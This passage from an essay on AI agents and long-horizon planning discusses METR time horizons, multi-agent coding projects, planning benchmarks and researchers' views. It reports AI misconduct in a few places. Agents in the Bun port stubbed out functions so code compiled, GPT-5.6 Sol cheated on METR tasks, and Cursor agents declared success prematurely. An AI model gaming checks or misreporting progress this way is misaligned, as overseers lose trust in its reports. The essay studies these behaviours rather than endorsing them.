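Outside such experiments, it is seldom clear what counts as one step. The research organisation METR therefore measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's 50% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of these results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. This chance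 is called the hazard rate, and if it is constant, success declines like the radioactivity of a decaying isotope:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

S(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes, and h is the 50% time horizon, which acts as the agent's half-life. One reason to expect this pattern is that longer tasks contain more steps, each of which could end the attempt. An agent with a half-life of 60 minutes would complete 25% of tasks that take a person two hours, 80% of those that take about 19 minutes, and 99% of those that take 52 seconds.

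Ord found that this model fitted METR's early data well. Later analyses fitted a more flexible curve:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

When κ is 1, this is Ord's model. When κ is smaller, success falls more slowly on long tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Fergus Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and at about 0.37 for people. With κ at 0.7 and the same 60-minute horizon, an agent would complete 16% of four-hour tasks, compared with 6% when κ is 1, but it would reach 80% success only on tasks of 12 minutes or less, compared with 19. In February 2026 Ord concluded that agents' hazard rate probably declines as a task goes on rather than staying constant.

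Zhao argues that this conclusion does not follow, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. If an agent has a half-life of four hours on half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the other half, its average success rate is about 55% on one-hour tasks, 38% on two-hour tasks and 25% on four-hour tasks. A single half-life that matched the one-hour figure would predict only 9% on four-hour tasks. The hazard rate is constant within every task, but it appears to decline in the average because almost all the longer tasks that the agent completes are easy ones.

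Running the agent twice on each task can help tell these cases apart. If the hazard rate is constant within each task, the chance of succeeding twice on a one-hour task equals the chance of succeeding once on a two-hour task. In the example, both are 38%. If the rate rises during a task, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is more likely than succeeding once on a two-hour task, and if the rate falls, it is less likely.

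When Zhao applied a test of this kind to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. The results suggested a rising rate for all five leading models in the older of two data sets and for nine of ten in the newer one. In the newer set, none of the leading models showed this pattern when the analysis included only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The test also assumes that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and neither assumption can be confirmed from the data.

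Even a clear result could mean either that errors build up during a task, as in self-conditioning, or that a task taking a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for the agent. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths. Sinha and colleagues did this with running totals, but METR's data contain each task at only one length.

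## Language-model agents on projects that last days or weeks

In MAKER, two rules in the prompt determined every move, so the model never had to choose what to work on next. Developers now also give language models projects such as "write a compiler" without listing the steps beforehand. For these projects they use agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop, for example by reading files, writing code, running it and checking the result. An agent may draw up its own plan or follow one that people have built into its harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and working routine.

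### What a harness contains

A language model can take account of only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A project that lasts weeks produces far more text than fits. Developers therefore split the work into many sessions and keep whatever has to outlast a session in files. A typical harness for long projects includes:

- a specification of the finished product
- a list of tasks, from which each session takes its next piece of work
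- notes on progress and failed attempts, which the next session reads first
- tests that show whether a piece of work is finished
- in some systems, separate planner agents that create tasks and worker agents that carry them out

The tasks are abstract actions, and the tests partly replace the descriptions of outcomes used in hierarchical planning. The warehouse planner of Marthi and colleagues could prove that an abstract action would work before filling in the details, whereas an agent with tests has to try something and then check whether it worked. This is often good enough in software, because a version control system such as Git stores earlier versions of the code, so a failed attempt is easy to undo, unlike a trip to the wrong airport.

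### A C compiler by 16 agents

Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into processor instructions. Carlini asked for a compiler that used no outside code, was compatible with the widely used compiler GCC, and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. He specified a few points of the design but not how to implement them.

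Each agent repeated the same routine:

1. It started with no memory of earlier sessions and read the instructions and progress notes.
2. It chose a task and claimed it by adding a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another.
3. It did the work, merged the result with the other agents' changes and removed its claim.
4. The harness started a new session.

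Carlini put no agent in charge and let each one choose its own task, which was usually the "next most obvious" problem. He spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback, because an agent with a faulty test solves the wrong problem. The tests printed only a few lines to avoid filling the context window, and they had a fast mode that ran a 1% or 10% sample, because Claude would otherwise spend hours on testing.

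Dividing the work among agents went well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, since each agent could take a different one. But compiling a working Linux kernel was a single pass-or-fail test, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then wrote a test that used GCC as a reference, compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. The selected files were fine if the kernel worked. Otherwise, the test could switch some of them back to GCC to narrow down the fault. This let agents work on different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, which is the kind of interference that makes any division into parts unreliable, and finding these pairs took a further technique.

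The project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code, can build Linux for three families of processors and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. But the programs it compiles run more slowly than those GCC compiles with all optimisation turned off, and it relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini judged that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's ability.

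The agents broke a large project into tasks without a human list. However, compilers are among the most thoroughly documented kinds of program, and textbooks have long taught how to divide them into stages. The agents had no internet access, but their training data presumably covered this. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code. One of his points, as summarized by Willison (2026) in *22nd February 2026*, is that AI coding automates implementation, which makes design more important.

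### Cursor's planners and workers

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, wanted to know whether hundreds of agents could do work that takes human teams months. Its main test was to build a web browser from scratch. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) and its sequel, Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, report the designs that the company tried:

| Design | Result |
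|---|---|
| One agent writes a detailed plan and follows it | It lost track of the work and often announced success far too early |
| Agents of equal rank choose tasks through a shared file | Twenty agents worked at the speed of one to three, and avoided difficult tasks |
| A planner sets out the whole approach, an executor manages workers, and a judge decides whether to continue | Everything waited for the slowest worker, and the plan could not adapt to new problems |
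| The executor also does the planning | It stopped starting new agents, did the work itself and declared the project finished too soon |
| A root planner creates tasks and can appoint subplanners | The system ran for a week without human intervention |

In the last design, the root planner writes no code. When it finds that part of the project can be divided further, it starts a subplanner for that part, which can start subplanners of its own. Each worker carries out one task in its own copy of the code, then reports what it did, where it departed from the task, and any potential problems. The planner that set the task uses this report to decide what to do next.

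Of the three software projects, this one comes closest to a hierarchy made by a machine, because the planners choose both the tasks and the number of levels. They have no dependable description of what a task will achieve before a worker attempts it, so they rely on the reports. Cursor's engineers assigned the roles, which they settled on after several failures, and the models were trained on a great deal of text about how people organise software projects. Lin's suggestion that the resemblance to human software teams is emergent behaviour, since nobody explicitly trained the models to work this way, therefore seems too strong.

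The agents wrote more than a million lines in close to a week and saved about 1,000 changes an hour at the peak. Lin says Cursor never meant the browser for outside use and expected imperfections. Line count is a poor measure of success because agents can write a lot of code that nobody needs.

Many of the faults came from the instructions. Agents told to implement the browser specifications worked on obscure features that few websites use. They neglected speed until people imposed time limits, and they used outside libraries until a later version of the instructions listed which ones to avoid. The structure of the first simple browser could not be extended into a full one, which Lin calls a failure of the initial specification. Wording also affected the size of the plan, since planners tended to produce only a few tasks when asked for "many tasks" but were much more ambitious when asked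 for 20 to 100.

Cursor also stopped requiring every change to be correct. Under that rule, one small error could halt the whole system while many agents tried to fix it at once. After Cursor dropped the rule, errors appeared and disappeared at a small, steady rate. This approach would not have worked for MAKER, because one wrong move would have spoiled its solution, but most software can contain errors for a few hours without harm.

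Agents of equal rank succeeded at Anthropic and failed at Cursor. The cause is unclear from the reports because the models and locking methods also differed, but the tests probably mattered a good deal. Carlini's agents could choose from hundreds of failing tests, each a separate piece of work, and they too got stuck when work on the kernel wasn't divided this way. A browser at an early stage has few parts that an agent can finish alone, so somebody has to define separate pieces of work.

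### A million lines of Rust in 11 days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated all of Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, from 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in Zig, which requires programmers to manage memory by hand. Mistakes in memory management caused many of Bun's bugs, and Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. For the translation, Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025.

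He rejected the idea of simply asking for a rewrite. The new program was to keep the architecture of the old one, almost file by file, and to pass the same tests. About 50 workflows, which are loops that assign tasks to agents, then took the project through these stages:

1. Sumner spent three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in Zig correspond to patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results up as a guide.
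2. Agents traced how long each piece of data has to stay in memory and recorded the answers in a table.
3. Agents translated three files as a trial.
4. They translated all 1,448 files.
5. They fixed about 16,000 errors reported by the Rust compiler.
6. They got the program's commands to run, and then worked through the failing tests.

For most tasks, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the author's reasoning, and were instructed to assume the code was wrong. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once.

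Sumner watched the output for most of the 11 days and changed the workflows when something went wrong. Soon after the full translation began, agents ran Git commands that disturbed one another's unfinished work, so he banned those commands. Later, when he asked for every part of the program to compile, agents replaced the faulty functions with empty ones, which compiled but defeated the purpose of the request. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem disappeared within hours.

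By Bun's account, the work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, and Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Before Sumner merged the new version, it passed all the tests, which contain almost 1.4 million checks on Linux alone. It still introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the code had a necessary step inside a safety check that Rust kept in the test version, which worked, but removed from the released version.

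Some outside evidence suggests that the translation was good enough for everyday use. Willison (2026) searched the installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found the names of 563 Rust source files, including some from Bun.

### Where the plans came from

| | What people fixed | What agents worked out | What guided the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | The requirements, the tests, the comparison with GCC, and special roles such as documentation | The order of tasks and most of the compiler's internal design | Test suites, then existing C programs and GCC |
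| Cursor's browser | The goal, the roles of planners and workers, time limits and forbidden libraries | The tasks, and how many levels of planners to use | Written specifications for browsers |
| Bun in Rust | The stages, the review routine, the old architecture and the rules for agents | The treatment of each piece of data, the placement of code with circular dependencies, and the individual fixes | The Zig program, compiler errors and Bun's own tests |

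The Bun project relied most on existing material for its plan. The old program contained hundreds of design decisions, and its list of files could serve as a list of tasks. Similarly, in another of Cursor's experiments, agents moved the company's editor from one interface framework to another. Over more than three weeks, they added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000. Lin reports that the result passed early checks but still needed careful review.

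The browser project had no earlier version to copy, so the agents had to supply more of the structure. It also has the least evidence of quality. All three accounts come from people whose companies sell the models or tools involved, and none compares the same project with and without the human preparation. The accounts show that agents can divide up a familiar kind of work and keep at it for days, but how well agents would do with an unfamiliar kind is harder to judge.

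### How METR measures task length

METR's 50% time horizon is the most widely cited measure of how well agents handle long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation obtains it. Skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length of the task is two hours. An agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

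S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

S(t) and h mean the same as in Ord's half-life model, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

Success rates on tasks of similar length can differ greatly from the average. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also does not measure how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

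In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It gave only a lower bound because it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its set of tasks. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks that it completes, and the set had too few that the best models failed. The problem was already visible with Claude Opus 4.6. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the model's 12-hour estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

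OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol added a different difficulty, because it cheated on some tasks. METR (2026) calculated its horizon in three ways:

- With cheating counted as failure, the horizon is about 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- With cheating counted as success, it is more than 270 hours.
- With those attempts left out, it is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

Excluding the attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of the model.

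### Long tasks that need little planning

Like the number of steps, the time a task takes is a weak guide to how much planning it requires. The Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs requires little planning, but at one move a second it would take a person 12 days without sleep.

METR guards against the simplest form of this problem by requiring each task to be a coherent whole. It would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. By that standard, much of the Bun port consisted of short tasks, even though the whole port might have taken three engineers a year. But the circular dependencies and some of the failing tests connected the pieces, so the port was not entirely a collection of separate jobs.

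But a task can be coherent and still need little foresight. METR's typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent that kept good notes could get through this by responding to the latest result. Another task of the same length might require the agent to choose a design at the start that determines whether a feature will be possible hours later. Both tasks count the same toward the time horizon, and a success counts the same whether or not the agent drew up a plan.

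METR's choice of tasks probably reduces the need for planning further. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work: few involve limited resources, few punish mistakes severely, and none involve other agents. An agent has most reason to plan when it could run out of something or make an irreversible mistake. Witkin also claims that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. He may be right, but the benchmark does show that newer models complete well-defined software tasks that older ones could not.

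Equal steps on METR's scale may not reflect equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the systems barely increased between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. An improvement from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. A direct measure of planning depth would need tasks in which an early choice affects a later step, and would need to vary the distance between the two while keeping everything else the same.

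### Readings from November 2026

The horizons also depend on which tasks are in the set. When METR (2026) revised its set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The revision shortened the estimated doubling time of horizons since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

METR released a larger revision in November, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. In one of these tasks, models designed new evaluations of AI systems,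 and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

Around the same time, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He found that the systems handled much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts implied. At 80% reliability, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than the chart's trend would predict. The comparison leaves out Anthropic, another leading developer, because it had not published comparable data.

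His criticism applies more to the extrapolations than to the measurements. METR itself expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, and it has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Real projects also tend to lack the clear definition and automatic scoring that METR's tasks have. Carlini and Sumner spent much of their effort providing both.

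### Planning problems with the names removed

Researchers can test planning more directly with formal problems, which leave out most of what a harness would supply. Each problem defines the states, actions and goal. The model has to return a complete plan, and a program can then check every step.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, and his colleagues used such tests to argue that language models could not plan on their own. In the 2024 position paper *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, they also argued that models could not reliably check their own plans. They proposed a loop in which a language model suggests a plan, outside verifiers look for errors, and the model revises the plan until it passes. The verifiers can guarantee that an accepted plan is correct under the definitions they use, however the model arrived at it.

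Some of their evidence came from changing the names in a problem. Replacing "pick up" with an unrelated or meaningless word doesn't change the problem's solutions. It doesn't affect a classical planner either, because the planner uses only the stated preconditions and effects. The language models of the time did much worse on the renamed problems, which suggested that they had relied on familiar words and remembered examples.

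In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp repeated this kind of test with three newer models, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. They used problems from an international planning competition and compared the models with LAMA, a strong classical planner. With the ordinary names, GPT-5 solved about as many problems as LAMA. All three language models solved fewer when the names were meaningless, but the drop was smaller than in earlier studies of other models.

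The claim that language models can't plan has become much weaker since 2024, at least for models that reason at length before they answer. These models still did better when problems used meaningful names, so some of their success depended on the meaning people had put into the words. The case for outside verifiers has held up better, because a model that solves most problems can still produce an invalid plan. All three software projects relied on compilers or tests to catch mistakes.

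These problems don't test whether a model can find its own levels of abstraction. People wrote the actions and predicates, and a flat plan counts as a full success. A model might think in larger steps, but the score doesn't measure whether it did.

### A simulated year in business

In Vending-Bench 2, a benchmark from the company Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate, order stock and set prices, without a test suite to work through or a formal list of actions and effects. Its score is the money it has at the end. In results from February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of about $8,000, roughly $3,000 more than Opus 4.5. Both models are now several versions old.

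An agent in this test has to judge for itself whether a supplier is too expensive or a product isn't worth stocking, and it may not see the effect of a bad order for weeks. In that respect, the task resembles ordinary work more than fixing a list of compiler errors does. But a vending machine business also repeats a short cycle of ordering, restocking and pricing, so an agent can do well without a plan for the year if it handles each cycle sensibly and remembers which suppliers to avoid.

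## Whether capability growth depends on machines inventing their own levels

The agents that wrote a compiler and a browser worked for days or weeks on kinds of software that people had built many times. Projects that take people months or years need more levels of planning, and if the project is unfamiliar, people may not have worked out what those levels should be. Some researchers think progress will stall until machines can invent their own levels. But enough training might make explicit levels unnecessary, and language models may already have learned most of the levels they need from human writing.

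### Russell's missing breakthrough

In his 2020 conversation with Carroll, Russell estimated that about half a dozen major breakthroughs separated the systems of the time from human-level AI. One was a system's ability to form its own hierarchies for making decisions. In the getAbstract interview, he named four breakthroughs: real understanding of language, a system's control over what it thinks about, learning that builds on earlier learning, and planning over long timescales, which he called the most important.

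Russell reasons from the size of the search. With ten choices at every step, a flat planner with a thousand times more computing power can look only three steps further ahead. Faster hardware alone would therefore never take it from planning a tenth of a second of muscle commands to planning a PhD. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell again listed decision-making over long timescales among the conceptual breakthroughs that AI needed. He considered such advances impossible to predict, and quoted the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who guessed in 1977 that they would take "five to 500 years".

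Russell still held this view in early 2026. In Hindustan Times' *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away*, he rejected the argument that larger language models and more computing power will produce real intelligence. In an interview by Sinha, *‘75 per cent chance Artificial General Intelligence will not succeed’*, he estimated a 75 percent chance that technical limitations will make the current push for artificial general intelligence (AGI) fail. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people in every area. If the push fails, he expects a "mini ice age" of about a decade in AI research.

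Russell also thinks the field is "stuck in a paradigm" of training circuits instead of developing programs, according to Hindustan Times' *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*. Later that year, in *TI pioneer* from the Estonian broadcaster ERR, he explained that programs are far more powerful than circuits, but a small change usually breaks them, so a learner can't improve them little by little. This matters for planning because a program can define a subroutine once and call it wherever it is useful, which is how ALisp represents abstract actions.

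By late 2026 he was more cautious about where the technology stood. Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* reports him saying that the heads of AI companies expect AGI between 2027 and 2030 and see more of the newest models than he does. As an outsider, he said, he does not know where the leading edge is. In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, he also said that AI systems are already better mathematicians than all the mathematics professors. Good mathematics often takes long chains of reasoning, so this claim is in tension with the idea that machines cannot yet plan far ahead, although a proof is easier to check than a plan for a career.

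### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun told Manyika that AI needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs", and he gave three reasons why language models will not be enough. The first is that a model does badly in the physical world if it has to predict every detail of what comes next, because most of those details are unpredictable. He granted that this matters less for text, because a model can assign a probability to each of a limited number of words.

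His second reason is that a pure language model does not search. It produces an answer token by token, without comparing where different answers would lead. Some newer systems generate many answers and select the best, which LeCun calls a very primitive form of search. He thinks a planner should search among abstract representations, as the upper level of his proposed architecture would, rather than strings of tokens. His third reason is that developers improve these models with answers from experts, and no set of answers can cover every situation a system will meet.

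LeCun's objection about search is weaker than it was. When a model writes "build the parser first" in a plan, those few tokens stand for thousands of later ones, so a model that compares several written plans is already searching among abstract actions. The objection still holds for tasks that people rarely describe in words, such as gripping a wet cup. LeCun also has a stake in the outcome, because he is executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, a company he named after the kind of intelligence he says current systems lack.

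Bouchard (2025) makes a blunter version of the argument in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, which puts hierarchical planning first on a list of unsolved problems and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. That claim is hard to maintain after Cursor's browser project, in which planner agents divided the work and created subplanners. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* notes that there is little hard evidence that larger models will stop improving soon. However, people would also see steady improvement if models were getting better at using familiar levels but no better at inventing new ones.

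### Twenty thousand decisions without a hierarchy

OpenAI Five suggests that a system can act sensibly over long periods without any explicit levels. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how it learned the computer game Dota 2 by playing against itself. In Dota 2, two teams of five players, each controlling one hero, try to destroy a building in the other team's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five acted 7.5 times a second, so it made about 20,000 decisions a game, compared with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go.

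OpenAI Five played the video game Dota 2 using a single neural network that chose a hero's action at every step, with no higher-level policy setting subgoals. The network had a memory of earlier steps, and a separate copy controlled each of the five heroes. In April 2019 the program beat the world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although people abandoned 3,140 of the games counted as wins.

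How far ahead such a learner looks depends on the discount factor γ, which its designers choose. A reward loses half its value after

t = ln 2 / −ln γ

steps. At 7.5 steps a second, different values of γ give these horizons:

| γ | A reward loses half its value after | Value, at the start, of a reward 20,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 steps, or 9 seconds | Practically zero |
| 0.999 | 693 steps, or 92 seconds | 2 billionths |
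| 0.9997 | 2,310 steps, or 5 minutes | 0.25% |

Small changes in γ therefore determine whether a program reacts to the next few seconds or can prepare an attack several minutes away. Designers can't just set γ to 1, because the further away a reward is, the more it depends on luck and other decisions, and the harder it is to tell whether a particular move helped. Even with γ at 0.9997, the discounted value of a win is close to zero at the beginning of a game.

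People closed much of that gap. The designers added reward signals for events such as collecting resources and heroes dying. They chose these signals at the start of the project from their knowledge of the game, and Berner and colleagues report that the signals were important for success. People thus supplied intermediate objectives without naming any abstract actions. They also scripted the order in which heroes buy items and abilities, and the courier that delivers the items. A purchase early in the game can affect a fight half an hour later, so these scripts handled some of the decisions with the longest-lasting effects.

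The program had further help from its input, which was lists of facts about the game rather than the picture on the screen. It also had a great deal of practice. At the peak, a single update of the network used 2.9 million time steps, about as many as in 147 complete games.

OpenAI Five thus shows that a learner can do without explicit levels when people shape the reward and practice is plentiful. But the network that learned Dota 2 may still have contained something like levels, since the small sequence models that Kobayashi and colleagues studied contained usable subgoals even though nobody had given them an upper level.

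### What hierarchy contributes to learning

Flat learners can sometimes manage long tasks, but hierarchical ones often do better. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) investigated why in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, using a simulated four-legged robot. It had to walk to the end of a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle out of its way, or push a small block to a target, with or without a maze. Hierarchical learners did well on these tasks, while flat learners made hardly any progress. In the best hierarchical method, an upper policy chose a new position every ten steps and a lower policy moved the legs to reach it.

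A hierarchy could help with training, because rewards pass back across ten steps at once and positions are easier to learn about than forces at the joints. It could also help with exploration, because a robot that tries to reach random positions gets much further than one that moves its legs at random. To separate these explanations, the researchers had a hierarchical agent collect experience and trained a flat "shadow" agent on that same experience. If the hierarchy mainly helped with training, the shadow agent should fail.

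It matched the hierarchical agent in every task except the corridor. To do so, it needed multi-step rewards, which means that it corrected its estimates with the sum of several rewards instead of one:

- One step: r₀ + γ × Q(s₁, a₁)
- Three steps: r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + γ × Q(s₃, a₃)

Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, and Q is the estimated value of what follows. Three steps worked best. The length of the upper policy's actions mattered less for training than one might expect. In two of the tasks, covering more than one step was crucial, but extending the actions further brought no consistent benefit.

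Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the hierarchical agents' advantage came from exploration. They then designed two simpler exploration methods, inspired by hierarchy, that made flat agents competitive. Their evidence comes from four related tasks with five runs each, and the researchers had specified that the hierarchical agents' subgoals would be positions, so people had supplied the state abstraction. In the Google experiments on internal reinforcement learning, however, better exploration alone was not enough.

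Levels can still be important for long projects. A company that tests two business strategies is exploring at the level of strategies, and it couldn't get the same result by varying individual keystrokes. But the finding suggests that some learners need levels only while gathering experience, and can then put what they have learned into a flat policy.

Researchers can use offline reinforcement learning to study the benefits for training separately, because the system learns only from existing recordings and cannot explore. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), Park and colleagues gave such learners up to 1,000 times more data than usual, but many still levelled off well below the best possible performance. The team identified the length of the horizon as the main obstacle. When they used techniques that shortened it, the learners improved much more as they received more data. A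 simple method called SHARSA performed best.

The paper is not framed as a reply to Nachum and colleagues, and the two results are compatible. Multi-step rewards themselves shorten the horizon, because information about a reward passes through fewer updates. Together, the studies are evidence against the idea that data alone will overcome long horizons. They also suggest that a system may need only longer steps, not levels that are meaningful to a person. It could use steps of arbitrary length, as HWM's upper model does.

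Longer steps can also discard information. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies three ways in which shortening the horizon can prevent a learner from finding the best policy. With multi-step rewards, this might happen if the recordings show a good opening move that a clumsy player always followed with a mistake. A learner that adds up the rewards of both moves will blame the opening for the mistake. Where a task is divided therefore still matters, even when the pieces have no names.

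### Levels inherited from language

Russell himself has described how an individual can plan with levels it did not invent. In the conversation with Carroll, he pointed out that nobody could plan to get a PhD before PhDs existed, and that emailing or googling someone became possible only recently. People have a "library" of such actions, from texting to emigrating, most of which come from culture. He concluded that, in a sense, the intelligence is not really in the individual.

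Language models may inherit this library too, since they learn from the writing in which people recorded it, though this inference goes beyond his remark. Manuals, recipes and project reports name abstract actions, explain how to break them down and describe the results, which is most of what hierarchical planners once needed experts to write. The model then has to fit the details to the situation. In late 2026 Russell called language models "imitation humans" and warned that they would take on human objectives, such as staying alive and gaining power. If models can absorb people's objectives from text, they plausibly also absorb people's ways of pursuing them.

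The coding projects fit this explanation well, since the agents worked in a field with decades of written advice on how to divide up the work. The explanation also fits well with the planning problems in which models did worse after researchers replaced meaningful names with meaningless ones. Inheritance would also explain why language models became useful for long tasks before anyone had solved option discovery.

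But this only moves the question of invention from the individual to the culture, since somebody had to create the PhD. A system that has inherited every existing abstract action may still be unable to add a new one when a new field needs it. Agents that leave notes for later sessions could in principle build their own culture, in which one agent's routine becomes a named step for the next. Sutton's OaK agent would instead derive such steps from its own experience. Text also covers some levels much better than others, because people write far more about organising a kitchen than about the muscle movements involved in wiping a table.

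### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) offers some evidence on how well models do when nobody explains the task. It introduces a benchmark of interactive games without instructions, so a player has to find out what the actions do and what the goal is. People can solve all of the games, but the best model at the benchmark's release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

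In July Claude Opus 5 scored about 30%. On September 3 the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores differ because the foundation ran the model with two harnesses. The 62.7% came from the Standard harness, which is provider-neutral and which the foundation uses to compare models. The 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context window.

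These features matter because a player learns the rules only by acting. If a model loses track of what an earlier action did, it has to find out again. Plausibly, GPT-6 Astra could work out many of the games under either harness but lost useful information more often under the standard one. The gap of 37 percentage points is therefore probably due more to memory than to planning. Judging by the foundation's description, OpenAI's engineers gave the model a better way to keep information but did not divide each game into subgoals.

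Even the lower score counts against the view that language models can only follow plans people have written down. It also counts against a strict version of the inheritance argument, since no manual for these games exists. But people designed the games for other people, so familiar ideas such as obstacles and targets may help. The scores also don't show whether the model formed abstract actions or got through each game with good short-term guesses. Researchers could check whether a model combines several actions into a routine early in a game and later reuses it as a single step. A game that a person can pick up without instructions is also far simpler than a month of work.

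### Research by AI systems

AI research is a better test of open-ended work because the researcher has to decide which questions to pursue. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI added that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that people had intervened in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

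Anthropic published a different measure the same month, in a post on the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervise the work that Claude "leads", and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The two companies' figures cannot be compared directly, because Anthropic's measures a share of all the work and the other describes the kind of task a system can do. Both companies also have an interest in showing progress.

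An outside study had less favourable results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering by themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly. Two cases are too few to generalise from, and newer models have appeared since. Still, these results fit METR's November finding that models are weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding.

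This pattern resembles the relationship LeCun expects to last for a long time, in which AI systems are diligent research assistants and people tell them what to work on. People choose the top level of the hierarchy and the agents fill in the levels below. Judging by the companies' numbers, agents seem to be taking over higher levels than before, but the numbers do not measure whether the agents' plans contain any steps that the research literature lacks.

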